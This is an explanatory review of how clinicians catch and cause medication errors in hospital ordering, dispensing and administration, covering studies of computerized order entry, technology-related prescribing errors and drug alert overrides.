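# How clinicians catch and cause errors in automated medication systems

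## How a drug order becomes a dose, and who can stop an error

Automated medication systems are the software and machines that hospitals and pharmacies use to order, check, dispense and record drugs. They include the screens where doctors enter prescriptions, the computer-controlled cabinets that store drugs on wards, and the scanners that nurses use at the bedside. Some newer checking programs use machine learning. Prescribers, pharmacists and nurses check what the software has accepted and check one another's work, so a wrong dose usually has to get past several people before it harms anyone. These clinicians also make errors themselves, sometimes because of the way a machine works.

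Medication errors are common in hospitals, but few cause harm. The National Academies' *Medication Errors*, a chapter that reviews studies published up to 2005, puts the rate at about one error per hospital patient per day. The numbers of errors that clinicians stop and introduce vary widely between steps of the process.

### From the order to the dose

A drug order in a hospital goes through four stages: ordering, transcription, dispensing and administration.

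At the ordering stage a prescriber, usually a physician, decides on the drug, dose, route and frequency. Physicians used to write orders by hand, but most US hospitals now have computerized order entry (CPOE), software in which the prescriber enters the order directly. It usually comes with decision support, which suggests doses, narrows the choices or warns about an order. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that in the 2016 results of a national survey by the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), 96% of hospitals used CPOE with decision support, and 99% had electronic health records, up from about 31% in 2003. The prescriber can still correct an error in the order, on reflection or after a warning, and if they don't, everyone who handles the order later has a chance to catch it.

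Transcription means copying the order into the records that the pharmacy and nurses work from. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) describes how two Boston hospitals did this in 1993. Unit secretaries without medical training copied the physicians' often illegible handwriting onto medication sheets, and a nurse had to catch any mistakes. An electronic order goes to the nurses and the pharmacy at the same time, and Leape and colleagues expected this to eliminate transcription errors.

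Next, a pharmacist reviews the order and can query it or decline to fill it. The pharmacy then prepares and delivers the drug. Many wards now have dispensing cabinets, computer-controlled drug stores from which nurses take the doses themselves. In the 2020 round of the *ASHP national survey of pharmacy practice in hospital settings*, 74.5% of hospitals named these cabinets as their main way of distributing drugs, though the figure is approximate because only 18.7% of the pharmacy directors approached replied. Pharmacists have also become more involved in direct patient care. *Clinical pharmacy services grow, but hospitals struggle to fill key roles*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports from the 2024 round that more than 75% of hospitals assign pharmacists to the direct care of most inpatients.

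At the last stage a nurse checks the drug against the patient's medication record, prepares it if necessary and gives it. Both the preparation and the equipment leave room for error. In Boston in 1993, nurses on the wards prepared roughly 40% of the intravenous drugs themselves, and one of the two hospitals had eight types of infusion pump, the device that delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. The main automated check is now barcode administration, in which the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug before giving the dose, and the computer compares both with the order. The nurse is normally the last professional to handle the drug, so after that only a second nurse, a relative or the patient could still notice an error.

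A nurse or pharmacist who doubts an order also has to find the prescriber and persuade him or her to change it. Leape and colleagues report that staff sometimes had trouble working out which physician had written an order. There were procedures for when a physician rebuffed a query, but many nurses and pharmacists did not know of them or did not think they worked. The investigators traced 17 errors to poor communication between services and four to conflicts of this kind.

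### Errors, injuries and interceptions

*About Medication Errors*, from the US coordinating council NCC MERP, gives the standard definition of a medication error as any preventable event that could lead to the wrong use of a drug or to harm while the drug is in the hands of a professional, a patient or a consumer. An adverse drug event is an injury caused by a drug. The two only partly overlap. For example, a patient with no known allergy may develop a rash from an antibiotic that was correctly chosen and given, which is an adverse drug event without an error. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms and Acronyms* therefore limits the term "preventable adverse drug event" to an injury that arises from an error.

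A potential adverse drug event is an error that could have injured the patient but did not. Either the patient was lucky or somebody intercepted the error, that is, detected and corrected it before the drug reached the patient. (Technology-related errors, to which the design, functions or required workflow of the system very probably contributed, can fall into any of these groups.)

The interception rate is the number of errors stopped divided by the number of all errors made:

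interception rate = errors stopped ÷ all errors made

The numerator of this fraction is hard to count, and the denominator is harder because nobody knows every error that people made. Researchers have to use the errors they found instead. Some audits therefore count separately the errors present in the charts, the errors staff detected and the errors staff reported.

In a small study at one city hospital, fewer than one medication error in a hundred injured anybody, and four in five drug injuries involved no error. Bates, Boyle and colleagues (1995), in *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events*, followed 379 admissions to three medical units for 51 days. They found 530 medication errors among 10,070 orders, and 53% of the errors involved at least one missing dose. Over the same period they counted 25 adverse drug events, five of which came from errors. An interception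 rate for all errors would therefore mostly reflect whether someone followed up on missing doses. For this reason, the larger Boston study, which much of what follows draws on, left out errors that could not have caused an injury.

### Boston, 1993

From February to July 1993, Leape and colleagues studied 11 medical and surgical units, five of them intensive care units, at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital. Trained nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked the staff about incidents and read every patient's record. When they found a possible error, someone from the same profession interviewed each person involved and promised confidentiality. Teams of physicians, nurses, pharmacists and systems analysts then decided at which stage or stages the error had occurred.

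A companion paper, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (Bates, Cullen and colleagues, 1995), reports 247 adverse drug events and 194 potential ones in 4,031 admissions. Of the 247 adverse drug events, 70 (28%) were preventable. Leape and colleagues analysed these 70 and the 194 potential events, 264 in all, and found 334 errors behind them.

| Stage | Errors | Stopped before reaching the patient | Interception rate | Not stopped, no injury | Not stopped, injury |
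|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 | 48% | 26 | 41 |
| Transcription | 40 | 13 | 33% | 25 | 2 |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 | 34% | 21 | 4 |
| Administration | 126 | 2 | 2% | 84 | 40 |
| All stages | 334 | 91 | 27% | 156 | 87 |

Nurses caught 86% of the intercepted errors and pharmacists caught 12%. Of the 63 ordering errors that were intercepted, nurses caught 55 and pharmacists eight. Almost as many errors occurred at the nurses' stage as at the physicians' (126 versus 130), but hardly any of the nurses' errors were caught.

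Much of this pattern follows from the order of the stages. A pharmacist or a nurse could still catch a physician's error, but when a nurse set a pump wrongly, no later stage remained to catch it. Most nurses worked alone most of the time, so the low interception rate at administration is not evidence that they were careless about one another's errors. Transcription does not quite fit this explanation, since a nurse could also catch a copying error, yet two thirds still got through. One likely reason is that nurses checked the drug against the medication sheet, so even a careful check would not reveal an error in the sheet itself.

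Staff also caught wrong doses more often than other ordering errors. They intercepted 35 of the 50 wrong doses that physicians ordered (70%), but only 28 of the other 80 ordering errors (35%). An odd dose is visible in the order itself, but an unsuitable drug often looks normal to anyone who does not know the patient. In 1993, pharmacists sometimes lacked the laboratory results and clinical details that would have exposed an improper order. They checked for allergies on a computer screen, which showed only the allergies that someone had written on the orders.

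About 12% of the faulty orders at these hospitals had been entered by computer and 3% had been given by telephone; most of the rest were handwritten. Because the 12% is a share of faulty orders rather than of all orders, it can't show whether computer entry was safer than handwriting. One of the two hospitals had only recently introduced an order entry system with dose information and reminders by the time the paper appeared. The figures are best read as a baseline for a largely manual process, with two large academic hospitals used to represent the rest.

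The absolute risk was small. Leape and colleagues estimate that the patients received about 700,000 doses during the study, so there were about five serious errors for every 10,000 doses.

### When a missed catch counts as an error

The total of 334 errors includes failures to catch someone else's error. If a physician ordered an overdose and the patient received it, the analysts counted an error at ordering, another at dispensing and a third at administration, because the physician, the pharmacist and the nurse had each had an opportunity to prevent it.

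Suppose that a physician means to order 5 mg of a drug and orders 50 mg. The pharmacist dispenses it, the nurse gives it and the patient comes to harm. Anyone who counts errors by where they began will find one, and it belongs to the physician. By the Boston rule there are three errors and no interception, and the nurse has caused as many errors as the physician. Now change the ending: the nurse finds the dose strange and telephones the physician, who corrects it. This time the nurse has one interception and no error. (The pharmacist presumably still has an error, although the example in the paper covers only an overdose that the patient received.)

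If physicians order the same overdose ten times and nurses stop seven (leaving out the pharmacist for simplicity), counting errors by origin gives ten physician errors, no nursing errors and an interception rate of 70%. The Boston rule adds a nursing error for each of the three overdoses that got through, which lowers the rate to seven in thirteen, or 54%, for the same events on the ward. The added errors lower the rate for the administration stage in particular, because they are counted only when the drug reaches the patient and so can never have been intercepted.

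Similarly, physicians wrote 15 orders for drugs to which the patient had a recorded allergy. Nurses intercepted ten such orders and gave the drug to five patients. Those five cases are counted as nursing errors, along with faulty pump settings and forgotten doses that began with the nurse, even though all five began with a physician's order.

The published totals give a rough idea of how much the rule matters for the whole study. Only 55 of the 264 events involved errors at more than one stage, so at most 55 of the 126 administration errors can have been failures to catch an earlier error, and at least 71 arose at the bedside with nothing wrong beforehand. Nurses made about 78 interceptions (86% of 91). Depending on how many of the 55 are excluded, nurses either caught slightly more errors than they started (78 against 71) or started many more than they caught (126 against 78). The true balance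 lies somewhere in between and cannot be determined from the published figures. By any of these counts, few errors were intercepted at the last stage, since two interceptions are less than 3% of even 71 errors.

The companion paper by Bates, Cullen and colleagues, which describes the same patients, attributes 56% of the errors behind preventable injuries to ordering, 34% to administration, 6% to transcription and 4% to dispensing. In the table above, 47% of the 87 errors that led to injuries occurred at ordering and 46% at administration. The companion paper's percentages fit a count of 70, one error for each preventable injury, with 39 at ordering, 24 at administration, 4 at transcription and 3 at dispensing. If that inference is right, counting one error per failed stage instead of one per injury raised the administration count from 24 to 40 and barely changed the ordering count. The two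 papers must also have classified a few cases differently, because the transcription count fell from 4 to 2. Readers relying on Bates, Cullen and colleagues' figures would put most of the effort into ordering, while those relying on Leape and colleagues' figures would divide it equally between the prescriber and the nurse.

### What each detection method can see

The investigators in Boston asked staff, read charts and held interviews. They did not watch nurses give drugs, so they probably missed many errors at the bedside. Mulac and Granås (2022), in *Detecting Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, reviewed 13 studies comparing at least two methods on the same patients or doses. The clearest contrast comes from a 2002 study in 36 hospitals and nursing facilities. Of 457 errors in 2,556 doses, direct observers found 300, chart reviewers found 17, and incident reports contained one.

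Direct observation also has limitations. It is expensive, people behave differently when someone is watching, and it detects few injuries, which may take hours or days to develop. The observer also usually compares the drug the nurse gives with the drug the physician prescribed. If the physician mistakenly orders 50 mg and the nurse gives 50 mg, the observer records a correct dose, whereas the Boston analysts would have attributed an error to the nurse.

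A chart audit has the opposite strengths. Reviewers can see the order, the laboratory results and what happened to the patient, so they are good at finding prescribing errors and injuries. They miss most of what nobody wrote down, including many errors at the bedside. In a 1998 study that Mulac and Granås include, chart review found 398 of 617 adverse drug events, a computer program that searched the records for warning signs found 275, and staff reports prompted by researchers found 23. Chart review took 55 hours of work a week, the computer search 11 and the staff reports five. According to the National Academies, only 12% of the events were found by both chart review and the computer search, so the faster computer search could not simply replace chart review.

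The method used to count errors can affect the reported rate more than any real difference between hospitals does. Across five US studies, the National Academies found between 12.3 and 1,400 prescribing errors per 1,000 admissions. The highest figure comes from Bates, Boyle and colleagues, who had a trained reviewer read the orders and charts and also prompted staff for reports. The definition of an error also affects the rate, since more than half of the errors they counted involved missing doses, which many people would not call prescribing errors.

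Incident reports, which staff file themselves, reveal the least. AHRQ PSNet's *Incident reporting system does not detect adverse drug events* (2017), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a 1995 study at one hospital where staff had reported only 6% of the known adverse drug events. To report an error, staff must recognise it, have the time to report it and not fear the consequences. A rise in reports may therefore mean that a hospital has become more open, with no change in safety.

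Intercepted errors, however, are hard to find without reports from staff. In the same 1998 study, prompted reports identified 61 of the 86 potential adverse drug events, while chart review found 23 and the computer two. An error corrected in time leaves no injury for a reviewer to find and often no trace in the record. Leape and colleagues describe a physician who orders a wrong dose by telephone. The nurse objects, the physician changes the dose, and the nurse writes down only the corrected order. Because such catches went unrecorded, Leape and colleagues thought the true interception rate in Boston might well have been considerably higher than the one they measured.

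## Errors that computerized ordering prevents and errors it facilitates

Computerized order entry almost eliminates certain errors, because nobody has to decipher handwriting and the software can require a dose and a route before it accepts an order. Its effect on injuries is harder to establish. In an early test, *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998) counted the serious errors that nobody intercepted in six medical and surgical units of a large hospital, over six months before physicians began entering orders by computer and nine months afterwards.

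| Events per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors not intercepted | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% | .01 |
| Of these, potential adverse drug events | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% | .002 |
| Of these, preventable adverse drug events | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% | .37 |

The first row is the sum of the other two, so about 86% of the improvement came from errors that had injured nobody. With a P value of .37, a difference in injuries at least this large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons even if the software had no effect on them. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Another possible reason is that many injuries begin at the bedside, where order entry changes less, but this can't be the whole explanation because Bates, Leape and colleagues saw errors decline at every stage. They also gave half of the units a team programme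 that changed the pharmacists' role, and it brought no further benefit.

Later studies of adults are more encouraging about injuries. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a meta-analysis with a literature search up to September 2013, pools 16 studies that compared computer and paper ordering, six of which also counted preventable injuries. Preventable injuries were about half as common with computer ordering (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71), and so were errors (0.46). Thirteen of the 16 studies compared one period with a later one, so other improvements made in the same years may explain part of the difference.

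The results for children are more mixed. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, which reviews trials of electronic prescribing in children, lists 15 that counted medication errors. Nine found a statistically significant reduction, four found a smaller reduction that could have been due to chance, and two found a slight increase. AHRQ PSNet describes a study of hospitalised children in which, as in the 1998 study, fewer serious errors reached the patients but injuries did not decrease. Dosing errors, the most common type in children, did not decrease either, although the software had features designed to prevent them.

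### Two commercial systems in Sydney

The hospital in the 1998 study had written its own software, but most hospitals buy theirs. In *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012) tested whether purchased systems work as well. They studied two teaching hospitals in Sydney, where one installed a Cerner system and the other installed MedChart. Independent pharmacists reviewed the drug charts on three wards before and after the change, and on three wards of the Cerner hospital that stayed on paper.

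The pharmacists separated procedural errors, such as an illegible or incomplete order, from clinical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose. Almost three quarters of the errors in paper orders were procedural. The software removed over 90% of these at both hospitals, and total errors fell by 57% to 66% on the three wards that used it. On the wards that kept using paper, total errors fell by 11% to 20%, which could have been chance.

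Clinical errors rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission across the three computerized wards, although the increase was statistically significant on only one ward. The pharmacists judged that the system had contributed to 358 of the 1,029 errors (35%) made after its introduction. Without these "system-related" errors, as Westbrook and colleagues call them, the clinical error rate would have been 0.83 per admission, significantly lower than with paper ordering. On these figures, the software prevented about 0.2 clinical errors per admission and introduced nearly 0.6.

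Only 11 of the 358 new errors were serious, meaning likely to prolong the hospital stay, require surgery or cause worse harm. Serious errors of all kinds fell by 44%, from 0.25 to 0.14 per admission, compared with a non-significant 17% fall on the paper wards. About two thirds of the 44% fall came from serious procedural errors, which almost disappeared. Serious clinical errors fell from 0.17 to 0.13 per admission, which could be chance. A hospital that adopted either system could therefore expect a gain in safety, mainly because its orders would be complete and readable.

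### The 22 error risks in Philadelphia

In *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, published seven years before the Sydney results, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) described the errors that order entry encourages. Between 2002 and 2004 they studied the system at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. They surveyed 261 doctors in training (88% of the system's users), ran five focus groups and 32 long interviews, and followed doctors and nurses at work. They identified 22 types of error risk and sorted them into two groups.

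Ten of the 22 arose because information was scattered across several computer and paper systems. For example, the screen displayed the dose units that the pharmacy stocked, and doctors mistook the smallest one for the recommended starting dose, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians. Antibiotic orders lapsed after three days unless a doctor renewed them, but the reminder was a sticker on the paper chart, and the doctors were ordering on the computer. EmpowHER's *Computerized Prescription Entry Systems May Cause Some Medication Errors, While Preventing Others* reports that 73% of the house staff surveyed had used the display to work out the minimum effective dose of an unfamiliar drug, and 83% had seen gaps in antibiotic treatment in a three-month period.

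The other 12 were interface flaws, where the way the software made people work did not fit the ward. For instance, it listed patients alphabetically instead of by medical team. *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* (Chin, 2005) describes how doctors picked the wrong patient because the names were close together in small type and did not appear on every screen. A doctor might also have to open as many as 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs, which made it easy to enter a new order without cancelling the old one.

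The study quickly drew criticism. Eclipsys, which made the system, pointed out that the researchers had studied a first-generation product at a single hospital, and that the company no longer sold it. The software dated from the late 1960s, and the hospital replaced it in 2004. David Bates, who had led the 1998 study, objected that Koppel's team had not measured whether order entry raised or lowered the error rate.

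Bates was right about this. The researchers collected reports of risks and did not count errors against the number of orders. Gaps in antibiotic treatment were a widely known problem, since 83% of doctors had seen one, but many of them may have seen the same few patients. The survey also didn't compare the system with paper ordering, so it can't show whether the hospital was safer before. It was valuable for its descriptions, which showed hospitals what to look for. Koppel accepted that many newer systems had fewer of these flaws, but said that they had introduced new kinds of error and that he had seen the same pattern at hospitals using them. The Sydney counts later supported him, since two newer products each produced their own types of error.

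### Deaths after a change to computer ordering

The most alarming result came from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh, which switched to a commercial ordering system over six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order*, studied 1,942 children whom other hospitals had transferred there for specialised care. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%), and in the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the switch as before it (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

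Carcillo suspected that delays explained the rise in deaths. In an interview for *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), he said that a doctor could write an order by hand in seconds, whereas an order for a child in intensive care might take 10 to 20 clicks. While a pharmacist was working on an order, the doctor could not enter more. Nurses had previously taken urgent drugs from a dispensing cabinet near the bed, but now someone had to enter the order in the computer first. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, add that the hospital had moved the drugs from the bedside to the pharmacy. If Carcillo is right, children could have died even though every order was correct, and the rise in deaths would be compatible with an earlier study at the same hospital, mentioned by MDedge, in which adverse drug events decreased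 after the switch.

The study could not test this explanation because the hospital introduced the software, moved the drugs and changed the working rules at the same time. A letter in reply, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006), raised this objection in its title. The two periods also differed in season. The hospital introduced the system in October, so the five months afterwards fell largely in winter, while the 13 months before covered a full year.

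The closest comparison is with a children's intensive care unit in Seattle that installed the same system. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, found that mortality was 4.22% in the 13 months before installation and 3.46% in the 13 months after, but the difference could have been chance. Mortality among transferred children went from 9.6% to 6.29%, but this group had only 284 children. They also found no increase in the first five months after installation, the period studied in Pittsburgh.

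Seattle introduced the system second, and leaders of the two hospitals met beforehand to work out what had gone wrong at the first, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011). Seattle prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way of getting emergency drugs without the computer, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Both hospitals used the same software, so the different outcomes suggest that how a hospital introduces a system matters a great deal. But Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, a set of commentaries by seven specialists, call the two studies "almost non-comparable" because their designs and the way each hospital introduced the system differed so much.

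Other hospitals did not repeat the Pittsburgh result. Keene, Ashton and colleagues (2007), in *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system*, studied newborns and children in intensive care at Montefiore Medical Center in New York. Twenty-nine of the 917 patients admitted before computerized ordering began died (3.16%), compared with nine of the 374 admitted in the six months after (2.41%). The study had about an 82% chance of detecting an increase of the size the researchers were looking for. A later study of critically ill patients in an emergency department, *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, also reports no change in mortality.

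Stanford Medicine (2010) announced that mortality at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital was 20% lower in the 18 months after it introduced order entry, with a confidence interval of 0.8% to 40%. The researchers noted that other improvements in care may have contributed. Like the Pittsburgh study, this one compares a hospital with its own past during a period when much else was changing, so neither is good evidence that order entry itself kills or saves children. The Pittsburgh study does give hospitals good reason to check, before they switch, how long an urgent drug will take to reach a patient.

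### Seven mechanisms

To prevent a technology-related error, a hospital has to know how it happened. For example, a patient may receive a patch with the wrong strength of fentanyl, a strong opioid, because the doctor clicked on the wrong line of a menu or left a default strength unchanged. The chart shows the same wrong dose in both cases, but the remedies are different. In *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation*, Raban, Merchant and colleagues (2024) therefore classify these errors by mechanism, separately from the clinical result. Two pharmacists reviewed 1,696 prescribing errors at a children's hospital in Sydney. They examined how each doctor had entered the order and then tried to reproduce the error in a test copy of the software.

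Many of the errors involve an "order sentence", a prewritten prescription that the doctor selects and can then edit.

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong configuration or malfunction | An order sentence in the system contains a mistake, and the doctor selects it |
| Wrong patient's record | A colleague has left another patient's record open on the computer, and the doctor orders in it |
| Selection | The doctor clicks on the wrong order sentence in a drop-down menu |
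| Construction | The doctor builds an order from scratch and types the child's weight incorrectly |
| Editing | The doctor changes an intravenous order for ondansetron (a drug for nausea) to an oral one but leaves in "infuse over 15 minutes" |
| Workflow that differs from paper | The doctor means to write a prescription for the patient to take home and creates an order for the ward |
| Hybrid systems (a contributing factor) | One doctor orders a drug on a paper chart and another orders it again on the computer |

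Raban, Merchant and colleagues treat hybrid systems, which combine paper and electronic orders, as a contributing factor because such systems usually occur together with another mechanism of error. For example, a hospital that keeps some orders on paper may ask doctors to enter a placeholder on the computer to show that a paper order exists. If a doctor uses the placeholder incorrectly, the patient may get the drug twice. That error has two mechanisms, the hybrid system and the incorrect use of the placeholder. About a quarter of the 526 technology-related errors in their study had more than one mechanism.

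An error caused by the new workflow is easy to miss because every step can look reasonable. Suppose two doctors have the same child's record open and the first orders paracetamol. The second doctor's screen shows the old list until someone refreshes it, so he or she orders paracetamol too. On a paper chart, the second doctor would normally have seen the first order while writing underneath it.

The two pharmacists agreed well when they separately judged a sample of 231 errors. Their kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance and have a maximum of 1, were 0.79 for whether an error was technology-related and 0.80 for its mechanism. However, both had helped develop the classification, and nobody outside the project has yet joined such a test.

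### Four years at a children's hospital

*Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) tested whether technology-related errors become less common as staff get used to a system. It covered nine general wards of a 300-bed children's hospital in Australia that introduced electronic prescribing in 2016. Research pharmacists reviewed 35,322 orders from three periods: the first 70 days, a few months one year later, and a few months in 2020. They found 1,315 prescribing errors with at least moderate potential for harm, and judged 428 of them (33%) to be technology-related.

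| | Just after launch | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders reviewed | 15,844 | 8,882 | 10,596 |
| Errors of at least moderate potential harm | 744 | 299 | 272 |
| Technology-related errors | 233 | 77 | 118 |
| Share of errors that were technology-related | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| Technology-related errors per 100 orders, adjusted (95% confidence interval) | 1.49 (1.06–1.92) | 0.87 (0.61–1.14) | 1.11 (0.86–1.37) |
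| Rate relative to launch (95% confidence interval) | 1 | 0.60 (0.41–0.89) | 0.80 (0.59–1.08) |

After one year, the rate was 40% lower than at launch, but after four years it was no longer significantly different. Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues conclude that these errors persist, and the data clearly support that. It is less certain that the rate rose again after the first year, because the intervals for the first and fourth years overlap. The fourth-year interval runs from a 41% reduction to an 8% increase since launch.

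The share of errors that were technology-related rose to 43% partly because other errors became rarer. The counts in the table show that prescribing errors without a technological cause fell by more than half over the four years, from 3.2 to 1.5 per 100 orders, while technology-related errors fell by about a quarter. The total fell from 4.7 to 2.6, so the hospital's prescribing became safer overall, although technology-related errors proved hardest to reduce. These rates are not adjusted for differences between the patients.

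The same caution applies to errors with major potential harm. In the fourth year, 21 of 26 were technology-related (81%), compared with 69 of 110 just after launch (63%). With only 26 errors, the true fourth-year share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The rate of technology-related errors of this severity fell from about 44 to 20 per 10,000 orders. The pharmacists were rating the harm an error could have done to a child. Only a few errors at any time could have been fatal, including two in the fourth year, one of them technology-related.

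At the adult hospitals in Westbrook and colleagues' study, about 13% of serious errors were technology-related (11 of 87, assuming that the 87 include the technology-related ones), compared with 33% of potentially harmful errors at the children's hospital. Children's doses may explain some of the gap, because doctors calculate them from weight and have more to enter and edit. The two studies also used different scales of harm. Only 3% of the technology-related errors at the adult hospitals were serious, but this figure isn't comparable with the 33% because it is a share of technology-related errors, not of harmful ones.

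The most frequent mechanism in all three periods was a workflow that differed from paper. Typically, the doctor had not looked at the patient's current drug list before ordering, which usually led to a duplicate order. This often happened with order sets, groups of orders that the doctor places together, because the order-set screen hid most of the list. Errors from hybrid systems were the second most frequent at launch, when staff were copying paper charts into the computer, and declined once the copying was done. Selection and editing errors declined in the first year and then rose slightly, though the rise could be due to chance. Oxycodone, an opioid, was the drug most often involved.

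Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggest two reasons why the errors lasted. New junior doctors arrive every year and have to learn the system. And the people who maintain the software learn of problems mainly through user requests and incident reports, which do not show how often a given error happens.

### Whether the software could have stopped them

In 2021, five years after the launch, the research pharmacists entered all 428 faulty orders into a test version of the current system to see whether its decision support would have guarded against each error. It would have done so for 140 (33%). For 99 of these, the system offered guidance, such as a prewritten order or red lettering for a high-risk drug. For 30, it displayed an information alert that the doctor could simply close, and for one, an alert that required the doctor to give a reason for continuing. The system made only ten errors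 impossible to repeat, by blocking them or not offering the wrong option. One block prevented doctors from leaving a dose in milligrams per kilogram without calculating the total.

The 33% is an upper estimate of what the system would prevent in practice, because it assumes that doctors use the guidance as intended. For 130 of the 140 errors, they were free to ignore it. Order sentences had been part of the software since 2016, so some of these errors probably happened even though the guidance was already available. Doctors can also cause new errors by choosing the wrong order sentence from a menu.

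An alert for duplicate drugs would have caught some of the repeated orders, which were the most common problem. But Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues point out that such alerts appear so often for sensible orders that doctors stop reading them. The alerts also cannot detect a drug ordered on paper. An up-to-date drug list that stays visible while the doctor is ordering would address the cause more directly.

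### Who caused the wrong click

A doctor who wants ordinary oxycodone tablets may click on the controlled-release version one line below. The doctor could have checked the selection, but the menu's designer had put two easily confused products next to each other. To make the same error on paper, the doctor would have had to write out the wrong name. Both the click and the menu were necessary for the error, so there is no factual answer to which one really caused it.

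Prescribers tend to blame themselves for selecting the wrong item from a menu. Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020), in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists who prescribed at an English hospital, and 18 of them mentioned this kind of error. A junior doctor said that it was easy to click on the wrong drug, but that "obviously you are responsible". Usability specialists put more weight on the design. An AHRQ PSNet commentary on one such case describes an interface that leads users into mistakes, and reports that experts had traced 12 of 18 basic problems in order entry systems to usability flaws.

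Raban, Merchant and colleagues count an error as technology-related if it would have been unlikely or impossible on paper. The oxycodone error meets this criterion. If the doctor had instead chosen the controlled-release product on purpose, not knowing how the two products differed, the order and the danger to the patient would have been the same, but the error would not count because it came from a lack of knowledge. A reviewer who sees only the record has to infer which happened.

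Whether an error counts as technology-related can depend on small details. In one case, a child received a wrong dose because the weight in the order was wrong. One reviewer called this a construction error and therefore technology-related. A closer look at the record showed that the doctor had correctly copied an outdated weight from the emergency department's notes, so the error no longer counted as technology-related.

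The definition also leaves out errors that the software failed to prevent but did not cause. If a doctor orders ten times the right dose out of ignorance and no warning appears, the error does not count as technology-related, even if a simple dose limit would have stopped it. The total would be much higher if the definition included missing safeguards, so the published figures don't show how many errors better software could prevent.

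The Sydney study of adult wards shows how much the count of system-related errors can depend on the definition. In MedChart, a morning order for metformin, a diabetes drug that patients should take with food, had a default time of 8:00. Breakfast was at 7:00, and the doctor was supposed to change the time by hand. Timing errors at the hospital using MedChart rose from 0.03 to 0.26 per admission, and Westbrook and colleagues attribute the rise to the system's design. Yet they included none of these 120 timing errors in the 358 errors they counted as system-related. They counted an error only if there was little possibility of another cause, such as a lack of knowledge, and a doctor who left the default time unchanged may not have known when the patient should take the drug. Including all 120 would have raised the share of errors linked to the system from 35% to 46%. At least some of them would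 probably count under the newer classification, which has a category for unchanged default times.

Differences in method widen the range further. Redwood, Rajakumar and colleagues (2011), in *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?*, examined 485 incident reports from an English hospital and linked 73 (15%) to the use of its electronic system. They counted only incidents that would not have occurred without the system, but they covered every stage from prescribing to administration. Nearly half of the 73 were missing electronic signatures, where a nurse had given a drug, or said so, but the computer had no record of it. In some of these cases another nurse gave the dose again. A review of prescribing errors would exclude all of these cases. Literature reviews that Raban and her colleagues cite give a median of 26% for hospital prescribing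 errors and a range of 1.2% to 77.7% for medication errors.

The evidence here favours changing the design of ordering systems to reduce wrong clicks. The hospital using MedChart had 0.23 technology-related errors in drug strength per admission, compared with 0.03 at the hospital using Cerner's system. For errors in the route, such as oral instead of intravenous, the Cerner hospital had 0.16 per admission and the MedChart hospital had almost none. The wards treated different kinds of patients, which may explain some of this, but general carelessness would not produce opposite patterns at two teaching hospitals in the same city. Westbrook's group also found fewer wrong selections where menus had fewer options.

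Training can help where a hospital cannot change its software, but unlike a menu correction, it has to be repeated for every new group of doctors. The children's hospital in Sydney has since revised its menu for intravenous routes and made it harder to select a controlled-release opioid by accident.

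## Why clinicians override most drug alerts

Redesigned menus can prevent wrong clicks, but they do little when a prescriber deliberately chooses an unsuitable drug or dose. The software's defence against those errors is the drug alert, an on-screen warning about an order. Clinicians override most alerts, meaning they continue without making the change the alert calls for. The reason usually given is alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts after seeing many of little value. Another reason is that most alerts don't point to a real problem, so even a clinician who read every one carefully would override most of them.

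### How an alert is generated

Drug alerts are based on a database of rules, which hospitals usually buy from a specialist company. A rule might state, for example, that two drugs interact or that a dose is too high for a patient with poor kidney function. When a prescriber selects a drug, the software checks the order against these rules and the patient's record, including other drugs, allergies, age and sometimes laboratory results. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system at a large teaching hospital in Seoul. It checked orders for ten kinds of problem, including dose, allergy, duplication, pregnancy and drug interactions, and the supplier updated the rules every month.

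A rule usually has a severity level, and the hospital can choose which levels trigger a visible alert. A passive alert is a message or coloured flag that needs no response. An interruptive alert opens a window that the prescriber has to close, sometimes by giving a reason for continuing. A hard stop, the strictest form, blocks the order until the prescriber changes it or gets outside approval. The hospital in Seoul chose passive alerts. A line of text appeared under the order as the doctor typed it, in red for the most serious problems, and disappeared if the doctor revised the order.

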